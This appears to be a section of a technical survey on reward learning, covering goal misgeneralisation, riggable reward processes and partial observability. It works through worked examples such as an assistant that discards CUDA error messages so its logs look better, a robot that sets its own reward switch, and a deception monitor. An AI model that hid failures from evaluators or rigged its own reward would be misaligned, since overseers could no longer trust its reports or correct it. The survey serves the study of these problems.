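In a later version of the paper, the researchers try to define "skilled at something else" precisely. Their method compares two explanations of a path through a grid: either an agent was heading for some square, or a device was following a fixed rule for responding to whatever was directly in front of it. For a path the researchers wrote to lead to the goal's old position, the calculated probability that an agent had produced it was 99.99 percent. For a path that moved at random until it happened on a memorised route, the probability was less than 7 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that it is hard to decide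 which possible goals to include.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a better prompt or a little extra training would get it to do the task. Otherwise, the paper counts the failure as lost competence.

The line between a wrong reward and a wrong goal is less clear when the system infers the reward itself. In an example by Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. She cares most about avoiding stops, but also dislikes high prices and night flights. Both times, she took the only non-stop flight on offer. A reward that favours expensive night flights, as long as they are non-stop, explains her choices equally well, and an assistant that learns this reward later books the worst flight available. Shah and colleagues call this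 goal misgeneralisation because the assistant predicted every training choice correctly. Someone who treats the inferred preferences as a learned reward would call the same failure partial identifiability.

### CoinRun

Koch and colleagues described their experiments as the first explicit demonstration of the problem in deep reinforcement learning. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels of this kind, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it was in the way.

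Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured how often this happened. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels and missed it in about 41 percent, including levels where the agent died or got stuck. A simple baseline that moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50 percent. They note that their scores differ considerably from those in the original work, which used a different baseline.

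If the best policy collects every coin, the trained agent's policy bias relative to it is 0.08. The bias is slightly positive because the route to the end of the level often passes through the coin. A bias above zero is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned the intended goal. Shah and colleagues tested this more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests it had been hitting the coins by accident.

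Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the training levels. The higher the percentage, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of each training level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. A little variety in training can be enough to teach an agent to pursue the coin, but in both experiments the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

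### Following the wrong guide

The CoinRun agent gained little from its skill, but skill can also make a policy perform worse than a random one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training it often had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner.

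The test replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, steering skilfully around obstacles while losing more and more reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The policy bias was negative relative to either, although the training reward was correct and had never given the agent anything for following a partner. The agent could observe the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down instead of changing its partner, it only got stuck near the top of the map.

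Researchers did not build this agent to show goal misgeneralisation, so it is better evidence than CoinRun that the problem can arise without a setup designed to produce it. But they chose the anti-expert, and a partner that is always wrong is an extreme test. Shah and colleagues say that examples like theirs provide little information about how likely the problem is in practice.

### One policy, several goals

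The definition assumes that a policy behaves as if it were maximising a single wrong reward. Koch and colleagues' own results raise doubts about this. Their CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor with the critic's apparent goal of reaching the wall would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases the actor kept moving right, through the wall.

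Researchers disagree more sharply about mazes. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. They reported that when they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a related network that was trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In the rest, it sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to neither.

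Walking to the corner and stopping there would not have maximised the reward in this network's training, because the cheese often lay a few squares away. The network therefore does not fit either half of the definition neatly, because the corner goal did not match the intended one in training and the network's behaviour did not consistently match either goal in the new mazes.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, and that the situation determines which one it pursues. They used three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths parted, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". This is good evidence that the choice is not random, but the predictions made only about 38 percent fewer errors than always guessing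 "cheese", so much of the behaviour remained unexplained.

They also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese, even though the agent sometimes walked away from it. Replacing the values in those channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed the move in only 11 percent. Raising a single value in one channel, out of the layer's 32,768 values, often sent the agent towards a different part of the maze.

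These findings count against the claim that training picks one goal from a set that all earn the full reward. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that a correct reward can leave unintended behaviour in place. Shah and colleagues don't require the network to contain a goal, only to behave as if it were competently pursuing one, and they allow for intermediate cases. In one of their grid worlds, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on short episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone. They still collected fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so their behaviour lay between the intended goal and the fully mistaken one.

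Designers can calculate policy bias without settling the dispute, because the calculation requires only the true return. If each piece of cheese is worth one point and the reference policy always goes to the corner and misses it, the maze network has a policy bias of 0.71 in the mazes that Mini and colleagues selected. The dispute matters when designers want to predict the bias in new mazes. If the network sought only the corner, it would fail whenever the cheese was somewhere else. If distance influences its choice, it will do well in some of those mazes and badly in others, and its average bias over one set of mazes may poorly predict its bias in another.

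### Training on the levels with the greatest regret

Levels that reveal the difference between the true goal and a proxy help little if training rarely uses them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a much lower true return there than the best possible. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let the true return of each level lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average, because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others.

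Real training stops at a policy that is only approximately best. If it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the highest, and α is no greater than ε, then it can stop at the proxy policy. For example, if 1 percent of the training offices have dirt away from the mats, the mat robot loses at most 0.01 on average. In a building where every level is distinguishing, it may lose almost all of the return. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related lemma for goals that have exactly the same best policies throughout training. An agent that is skilled at the unintended goal everywhere is then also optimal in training, so even perfect optimisation can't rule it out. Both results show that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

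Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret. An adversary looks for the levels where the current policy's return falls furthest below the best possible return, and the policy trains on those. For the mat robot, the adversary would pick offices with dirt on the bare floor. The robot's average regret might then rise from 0.01 to nearly 1, which creates a strong training signal to change the policy.

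The ideal version of this method minimises the greatest regret that any mix of levels could produce, an objective called *minimax expected regret*. If the policy can see which level it is in, a single policy could be best in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level the adversary could choose, and so on any mix of them, even if the mix changes after training. If the policy sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee is correspondingly weaker.

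Selecting levels by low return would be less useful because it could pick levels where the cheese is walled off. Every policy has a return of 0 on such a level, so the agent can't learn anything from it. The agent's regret there is also 0, so an adversary that selects levels for high regret would not favor it.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds and compared it with *domain randomisation*, the standard method, which draws training levels from a fixed distribution. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed before it generalised well.

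| Environment | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by the standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

These shares differ by a factor of ten, so the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite, is not a general rule. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods still worked at 1 percent. The simplest kept a collection of high-regret levels and trained on them repeatedly. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also randomly changed those levels to produce similar ones. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact regret, it generalised well in all three environments at every positive share they tested, down to 0.001 percent.

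Designers would rarely know the exact regret, because calculating it requires the best possible return on each level. The practical version instead used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. In Keys and Chests, this made ACCEL perform worse than the standard method. The agent needed keys to open chests but earned reward only for the chests, and it tended to collect far more keys than it could use. On levels with few chests, it rarely happened to get a high return, so the estimate of the best return was too low. This made the regret look small on the levels the agent needed to train on.

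The adversary also needs a way to find distinguishing levels. If the original distribution contains none, replaying levels from it can't help. ACCEL still solved the problem when its random changes could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner, but not when they left the cheese where it was. For the cleaning robot, someone would have to build a simulator that can put dirt on the bare floor.

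The main limitation for reward learning is that Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on the distinguishing levels, though they acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. Regret-based training brings the policy closer to the reward it receives, including that reward's mistakes. Under the vase robot's learned reward, for example, careful cleaning has some regret in a showroom full of vases. The adversary would therefore send the robot to showrooms more often, and training would teach it to stop being careful.

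Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve CoinRun levels where the coin had moved, without using any reward from those levels. Their algorithm, ACE, used unlabelled images from 50 such levels to produce two possible rewards, one for the coin and one for reaching the right. An agent trained on the average of these rewards collected 65.42 percent of the coins. When a person chose the correct reward after seeing one image for each, the agent collected 71.70 percent. Measured against the same baseline as before, the policy bias rose from 0.08 to 0.22 with the averaged reward and 0.36 with the chosen one. The result is promising but hard to check, because the algorithm is proprietary and its developers ran the test themselves.

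### Predicting the goal that training will produce

Since many policies can fit the same rewards, the outcome also depends on the network's inductive bias. Koch and colleagues expect a proxy to be more likely if it is simpler than the true goal, easier to predict, or gives more frequent signs of progress. Keys fit the last description because the agent came across them more often than it earned the reward for a chest. In another maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, although nothing in the training rewards made colour more important than shape.

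*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post based on a summer school discussion, offers an untested guess about why training might favor simple goals. A simple goal would fix fewer of the network's parameters, so more combinations of parameters would produce it, and training would be more likely to arrive at one of them. One commenter thought that the order in which a network learns things might matter more.

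*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the question on a larger scale than earlier work. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, with each agent tested in over 250 new environments, and examines whether knowing the pipeline is enough to predict an agent's behaviour. This includes training in several stages, where an early goal might affect what the agent learns later. Such a prediction would be more useful to designers than another example of failure, because it could warn them before they deploy the agent.

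The evidence from language models is thinner. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues about evaluating sums with exactly two unknown numbers. In each, the model's turns were questions about the unknown values, followed by the answer. Gopher handled one or three unknowns well, but when given 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. It behaved as though every sum required at least one question, as every example had.

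Their other case is less certain. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained so few harmful requests that "be informative" and "be helpful but harmless" earned the same reward. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so such advice may have earned a high reward. One of the developers guessed that ratings of such answers had been inconsistent. Without those ratings, an outsider can't tell whether the reward was faulty or the model learned the wrong goal from a correct one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among the ways AI models become misaligned, but illustrates it with the coin experiment rather than a language model.

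## Feedback that the agent's own behaviour shapes

In most of the examples so far, nothing the agent did could change what its designers learned about the goal. But an agent that acts while it is still learning its reward may be able to affect which reward it learns. Even if people only judge its behaviour afterwards, the agent may affect how much of it they see. In both cases, training can push a policy away from the goal even when people give honest feedback.

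### A robot with a switch

Suppose a household robot can tidy or cook, and a switch selects which of the two rewards it maximises. The robot does no housework until someone sets the switch. Five hours of the working day remain. The owner will arrive in one hour and is equally likely to choose either task. Each hour of tidying is worth 1 if the owner wants tidying, and each hour of cooking is worth 2 if the owner wants cooking. An hour of the wrong task is worth −3 because it wastes food or gets in the owner's way.

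The robot could wait for the owner, set the switch to cooking, or set it by tossing a coin. In the table, the learned return counts the reward the switch selects, and the true return counts the reward the owner would have chosen. The reference policy is to stay off all day, and the best available policy is to wait.

| Policy | Chance of ending up with the cooking reward | Learned return | True return | Policy bias |
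|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the owner | 50% | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Set the switch to cooking | 100% | 10 | −2.5 | −0.42 |
| Set the switch at random | 50% | 7.5 | −3.75 | −0.63 |

A learning process is *biased*, or *riggable*, if its expected conclusion depends on the agent's policy. Setting the switch to cooking is *rigging*, because it raises the chance of the cooking reward from 50 to 100 percent. Tossing a coin leaves that chance at 50 percent, so it doesn't bias the process. It still *influences* the process, because the toss now determines what the owner was supposed to decide, and the robot gains an hour of work.

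This kind of bias is a property of the learning process, whereas policy bias is a property of the resulting behaviour, and one can occur without the other. In this example, the coin toss leads to a worse policy than rigging does. Both select the task the owner wanted half the time, but the robot that rigs the switch does so on the days when the right choice is worth more.

The robot has separate incentives to rig and to influence. It gains from rigging because a full day of cooking is worth 10 under the cooking reward, while a full day of tidying is worth only 5 under the tidying reward. If cooking were worth 1 an hour, like tidying, the robot would have no reason to prefer either setting. It would still set the switch itself, because it earns more from five hours of work than from four.

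A learning process is biased if the learned reward depends on something the agent can predictably change, even if the robot never touches the switch. The blog post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* points out that a process is just as biased if the agent can trick or pressure a person into giving a particular answer.

### Asking a parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define these properties mathematically. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it assigns to each reward R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the average

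sum over all histories h of P(h | π) × (the expected reward function after h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers facts that the agent can't change. Each possible environment μ then fixes the probability of each reward, and the agent's observations merely help it work out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = sum over all environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

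For example, a child choosing between becoming a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The type of learning process depends on what the child believes the parents would say.

| The child's belief | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but their answer is unknown | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career whenever the parents disagree |
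| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career every time |

In the second row, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, and a child who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. If the answers only revealed a fact, both would have to be the correct career in that environment. They can't both be, so the answers do more than reveal a fact.

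Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process is equivalent to some uninfluenceable one. The two processes give the same expected reward function after every history and the same probabilities for the agent's observations. Since the agent maximises expected reward, they also lead to the same best policies. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough for this result to hold.

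Unriggable processes can still be unsafe. In the parents example, the equivalent unriggable process has to use odd rewards. If both parents would say banker, the correct reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. If they would disagree, it is half of each. After the mother says banker, these two cases are equally likely, so the average is exactly the banker reward. But the first reward counts success as a doctor against the child, which neither parent suggested.

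An unriggable process can still go badly wrong, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to get a reward for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours. The chance of a reward for white's victory is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then plays to lose. Its policy bias is negative when measured against a weak player that wins occasionally.

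### Worse for every reward

If the learning process is riggable, an agent may also choose a policy that is worse under every reward it could learn. A comment on the blog post gives an example in which designers want a system to ask before it acts, so they make every possible reward score asking above acting without asking. If the system gives someone heroin without asking, it sees a look of ecstasy and learns a reward of 5 for giving the drug and 7 for asking first. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a reward of −1 for giving the drug and 1 for asking. The system gives the heroin without asking because that earns 5 instead of 1, even though asking scores higher under both rewards.

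In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The banker reward gives 10 and the doctor reward gives 1, but asking the mother subtracts 1 under either reward. The child asks the mother and gets 9, because asking the father would lead to the doctor reward and only 1.

A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy would do better under every candidate reward, whatever the outcomes of the two policies. The best policy for an unriggable process never does this, but the best policy for a riggable process does so under at least one relabelling of the rewards. A relabelling changes which reward functions are attached to the process's conclusions but keeps its structure. A particular riggable process may therefore avoid the problem, as the household robot's does, because five hours of cooking is the best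 possible result under the cooking reward.

The condition "with certainty" matters because even an unbiased learner may choose a policy that is worse *on average* than another under every reward. The blog post raises this point and argues that such a choice can be right. Suppose the household robot waits for its owner and does as it is told. Under the tidying reward, this policy earns 4 when the owner chooses tidying and −12 when the owner chooses cooking, averaging −4. Under the cooking reward, it earns 8 when the owner chooses cooking and −12 when the owner chooses tidying, averaging −2. Staying off earns 0 under both, so its average is higher under each reward. But waiting scores badly only under the reward that turns out to be the wrong one. Under the reward the owner actually wants, it averages 6.

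This also reveals a difficulty with a remedy that a reader suggested in the comments, which is for the agent to choose its actions by its current estimate of the reward and update the estimate only after seeing the results. The system in the heroin example would then have no reason to try to acquire a more generous reward. But suppose the household robot judges its plans for the whole day by the average of its two rewards. An hour of tidying then scores −1 and an hour of cooking −0.5, so the robot does best if nobody ever sets the switch. It would therefore gain from hiding the switch, though not from rigging it. Someone who replied to the suggestion also noted that the current estimate depends on what the agent has already done.

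### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to define the reward counterfactually. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence that reward. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward itself. They can prevent this by telling it to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but the note isn't evidence of what the envelope would have contained without the agent.

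More generally, designers pick a default policy and define the correct reward as the one the learning process would have reached under that policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For the household robot, the default could be to leave the switch alone. The robot would then evaluate its options by the true returns in the table and wait for the owner.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world, where an agent could ask either parent and then collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step reduced the return by 0.1, and the mother was further away than the father. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to go straight to the mother, so her answer determined the true reward. The table gives the returns of the best policies the agents learned.

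| Parents' answers | Behaviour of the standard agent | Its learned return | Its true return | True return of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother anyway, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, with even odds | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
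| Unknown, but the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent avoids information. Until it asks, its reward is an even mixture of banker and doctor, which makes the money worth 5. The agent can predict that asking would reduce its reward to the doctor's 1, so it never asks. In the third row, the process is unriggable, but the agent still loses about half of the achievable return by asking the more convenient parent. That loss depends on the researchers treating the mother as the authority. If either parent's word were equally good, asking the nearer one would be sensible.

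Designers have to specify the counterfactual in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to be able to correct a mistaken reward later have to give up some protection against rigging. The researchers left open whether an "almost unriggable" process could be easier to specify and modify.

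### When evaluators see only part of what happened

An agent that can't alter the learning process may still control what people see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who compare two runs of an agent from incomplete records, such as logs. The agent sees the full state of the environment, but an evaluator sees only an observation o and forms a belief about what really happened. Let V(o) be the true return that the evaluator expects on the basis of that belief. The probability of preferring o to another observation o′ is

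1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(o) − V(o′)))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. This is the familiar behavioural model of noisy but sensible choice, applied to what the evaluator believes instead of what happened.

Standard reward learning treats the evaluator's answers as if the evaluator had seen everything. It learns V(o) up to a constant if it has unlimited comparisons and each state always produces the same observation. A policy's learned return is then how good its runs look to the evaluator on average.

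Lang and colleagues divide the discrepancy in two. The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse. Writing E⁺ and E⁻ for a policy's averages of these errors gives

learned return − true return = E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher learned return. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true return. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. In deceptive inflation, the agent benefits from making people overrate its work. In overjustification, it gives up true return to avoid being underrated, like a doctoral student who spends an entire supervision meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

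The main theorem compares a policy that is best by true return but not by learned return with one that is best by learned return but not by true return. If observations are deterministic, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. This follows almost directly from the equation above. The second policy has a higher learned return and a lower true return, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ with a higher learned return is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ with a lower true return is overjustification.

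The theorem shows which failures are possible but not how large they can be. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. Compared with the truly best policy, the policy that looks best must gain at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in true return. As in Wentworth's argument about accurate proxies, small evaluation errors therefore limit the harm, as long as they stay small for the policies that training might find.

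### Installing software from a log

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward. Trying to install CUDA adds another 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also run the CUDA installation with an option that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6.

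The evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely rates such a log at −2. The table shows this case with a 50 percent chance that the installation succeeds. It also shows a case where the chance of success is 10 percent and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that a log with no mention of CUDA means a hidden failure.

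| Policy | True return (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Learned return | True return (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

With the trusting evaluator, training selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, since the policy's E⁺ is 1.5, compared with 0 for the honest installation. With the suspicious evaluator, training selects the logged installation, although it usually fails and the assistant should have stopped. This is overjustification, since stopping has an E⁻ of 5.4, because the evaluator would take the silence for a cover-up, and the assistant avoids that penalty by attempting the installation where the evaluator can see it.

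The deceptive policy is much less harmful than the overjustifying one. Measured against an assistant that does nothing, which has a true return of 0, the deceptive policy has a policy bias of 0.86 and the overjustifying policy has a bias of −2.5. The overjustifying policy's log contains no deception, so designers who look only for lies could miss the more harmful policy.

Making evaluators more suspicious helps in the first case. Once they are more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure, logging errors has the highest learned return, as it should. In the second case, no level of suspicion helps. Hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it never looks worse than stopping and sometimes looks better. Lang and colleagues checked the five-sixths threshold, and the thresholds for other penalties, by training reward models on a simulated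 evaluator's choices. When the chance of success was 50 percent, the assistant switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted.

In their other example, success rather than failure can leave no message in the log. The assistant has installed the programming language Python and may add the package NumPy, for a reward of 5 if the installation succeeds and −1 if it fails. Failures appear in the log, but successes appear only if the assistant uses a verbose setting, which lowers the reward by 1 because people dislike long logs. With even odds of success, the quiet installation is best. But not trying also leaves no message and avoids the risk of a visible failure, so it always looks better to evaluators than a quiet attempt. If evaluators are more than 30 percent confident that silence means success, the assistant learns not to try. If they are less confident, it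 learns to use the verbose setting.

Not trying counts as deceptive inflation here because evaluators credit the assistant with work it never did. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, since the underestimation error falls to zero along with the true return, even though the assistant provides no justification at all. The two definitions are therefore best understood as describing which error changed, and only loosely as describing behaviour.

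These examples are deliberately tiny, and the evaluators are simulated. For evidence from larger systems, Lang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2024 in which language models became deceptive when trained with limited human oversight or partial observations. The theory also assumes that evaluators hold definite beliefs about entire runs, but people probably form rough expectations about a few features that matter to them.

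### Modelling what the evaluator saw

Part of the problem is that the learning algorithm assumes the evaluator saw everything. If designers knew exactly how evaluators form beliefs from each observation, they could build that into the algorithm. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback would then determine the true return of every run up to a constant and an *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that some reward on states could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. It vanishes if the only such change is zero. Any ambiguity that remains can alter which policy is best, whereas potential shaping cannot.

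In the NumPy example, silence could mean that the assistant didn't try or that it succeeded quietly, but other logs resolve this ambiguity. They contain the same states, so the value of not trying can be inferred from them. If evaluators are 90 percent confident that the assistant succeeded, and they rate a silent log 4.5 above that value, then a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than not trying, which is correct.

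In the CUDA example, the evaluators' answers don't fully determine the reward. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant set errors to be discarded. If evaluators consider the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for one and subtracting 100 from the reward for the other changes none of their answers. The learned reward could therefore favour hiding errors even if the model of the evaluator is perfect.

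Lang and colleagues compared standard training with training that used the simulated evaluator's true beliefs. The corrected version found the best policy in three of the four cases where standard training had failed. It failed in the CUDA example with even odds, where the ambiguity led it to keep hiding errors. One of the three successes was also in the CUDA example, and the researchers attributed it to luck.

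Designers would never know people's beliefs exactly. Where the ambiguity is zero, Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Where it isn't, modelling the evaluator may lead to a worse policy than standard training does, since some rewards that fit the feedback have best policies that are worse. The log misleads people because they don't know what policy produced it, whereas an ideal evaluator who knew the assistant's exact policy and understood its environment could judge its average return correctly without seeing any of its runs.

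### When the learning system is the one missing information

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers a learning system that can't see the whole state. For example, a chatbot receives a user's words but not the goals and beliefs behind them. It has to infer these with a learned model, and the model's errors can accumulate from step to step before they affect the reward.

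The bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first is sampling error, which shrinks as people make more comparisons. The second comes from the inexact model of the hidden state, and more comparisons do not remove it. The third comes from *regularisation*, an adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons contain little information about some features.

The guarantee requires the effects of past errors to fade, which Zolnouri and Cayci express as

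α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the predictions for the next state when the same action is taken in two different states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. Both lie between 0 and 1. When the condition holds, the average error in the inferred state is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error that the model adds at each step, however long the interaction lasts.

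Permanent changes make this condition hard to meet. A broken vase stays broken, and an intact one usually stays intact, so the predictions from those two states hardly overlap. If κ_P is 0.05, the condition requires κ_Φ to exceed 0.98, which means the observations contain almost no information about any hidden state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner might still do well without it. Zolnouri and Cayci bound only the error in the reward and leave policy training to future work, so their result does not directly bound policy bias.

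### Paying a monitor to find deception

Li and colleagues try to remove the agent's advantage by adding a monitor that reads the whole record of a run. The monitor earns a reward for exposing deception, and a separate verifier checks each claim before the agent loses any reward. Training updates the monitor faster than the agent, so the monitor can adapt as the agent finds new ways to deceive.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent has no incentive to deceive if the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from evaluation error. In the CUDA example with even odds, hiding errors gains 1.5 from evaluation error and produces a hidden failure in half of all runs, so a penalty above 3 per hidden failure meets the condition. A penalty above 2 would already make honest logging the better choice for the agent. The proof extends to a verifier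 that makes mistakes, as long as its average error on any claim is less than half the score for a correct claim and the penalties remain large enough.

In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reportedly beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0 percent at reducing deception in role-playing, and by 15.3 and 39.8 percent at completing web-search and shopping tasks, respectively, without deception. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. However, designers have to set the penalty without knowing how much the agent gains from evaluation error, because measuring that gain requires the true return.

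Removing deception also leaves overjustification in place. When a CUDA installation has a 10 percent chance of success and the evaluator is suspicious, an assistant that attempts it and logs every error deceives nobody. A perfect deception monitor would not flag this behaviour, so the assistant would keep making attempts that usually fail, and its policy bias would remain −2.5.

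## Measuring which way a policy leans

The policy bias of −2.5 in the CUDA example is easy to calculate because the example comes with a true reward. Most real tasks have no such reward, so researchers also rely on indirect measurements, each of which measures something slightly different.

| Measurement | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the policy by the true reward | A written true reward and many runs | Policy bias itself |
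| Comparing the learned reward with the true one | Both rewards and a sample of situations | A distance between the rewards |
| Counting choices where the goal and its stand-in conflict | Tasks built to separate the two | How often the policy follows the stand-in |
| Inferring a goal from behaviour | Candidate goals and a place to run other policies | How well a goal predicts the behaviour |

### Scoring by a known true reward

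In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) used PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent steers round a wall to a goal. They wrote the true reward themselves, generated training data from it, and learned rewards from the data in several ways. They then trained new policies on each learned reward and scored those policies by the true reward, averaging over nine training runs.

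Policies trained on the true reward averaged −5.19, and those trained on a reward learned through adversarial inverse reinforcement learning averaged −27.3. But the sign of the second group's policy bias depends on the reference used to measure it.

| Reference policy | Its true return | Policy bias of the −27.3 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on another version of the adversarial reward | −30.7 | 0.13 |
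| Trained on a reward learned from comparisons | −5.57 | −57 |

Both references are reasonable. The first shows whether one version of the adversarial method improves on the other, and the second shows whether it improves on learning from comparisons. The −57 is so large because the reference is close to the supposed best, as with traffic control earlier.

As in the tomato-watering gridworld, training on the true reward didn't always find the best policy. When the researchers moved the wall and trained again, policies trained on the comparison-based reward averaged −5.04, while those trained on the true reward averaged −6.59.

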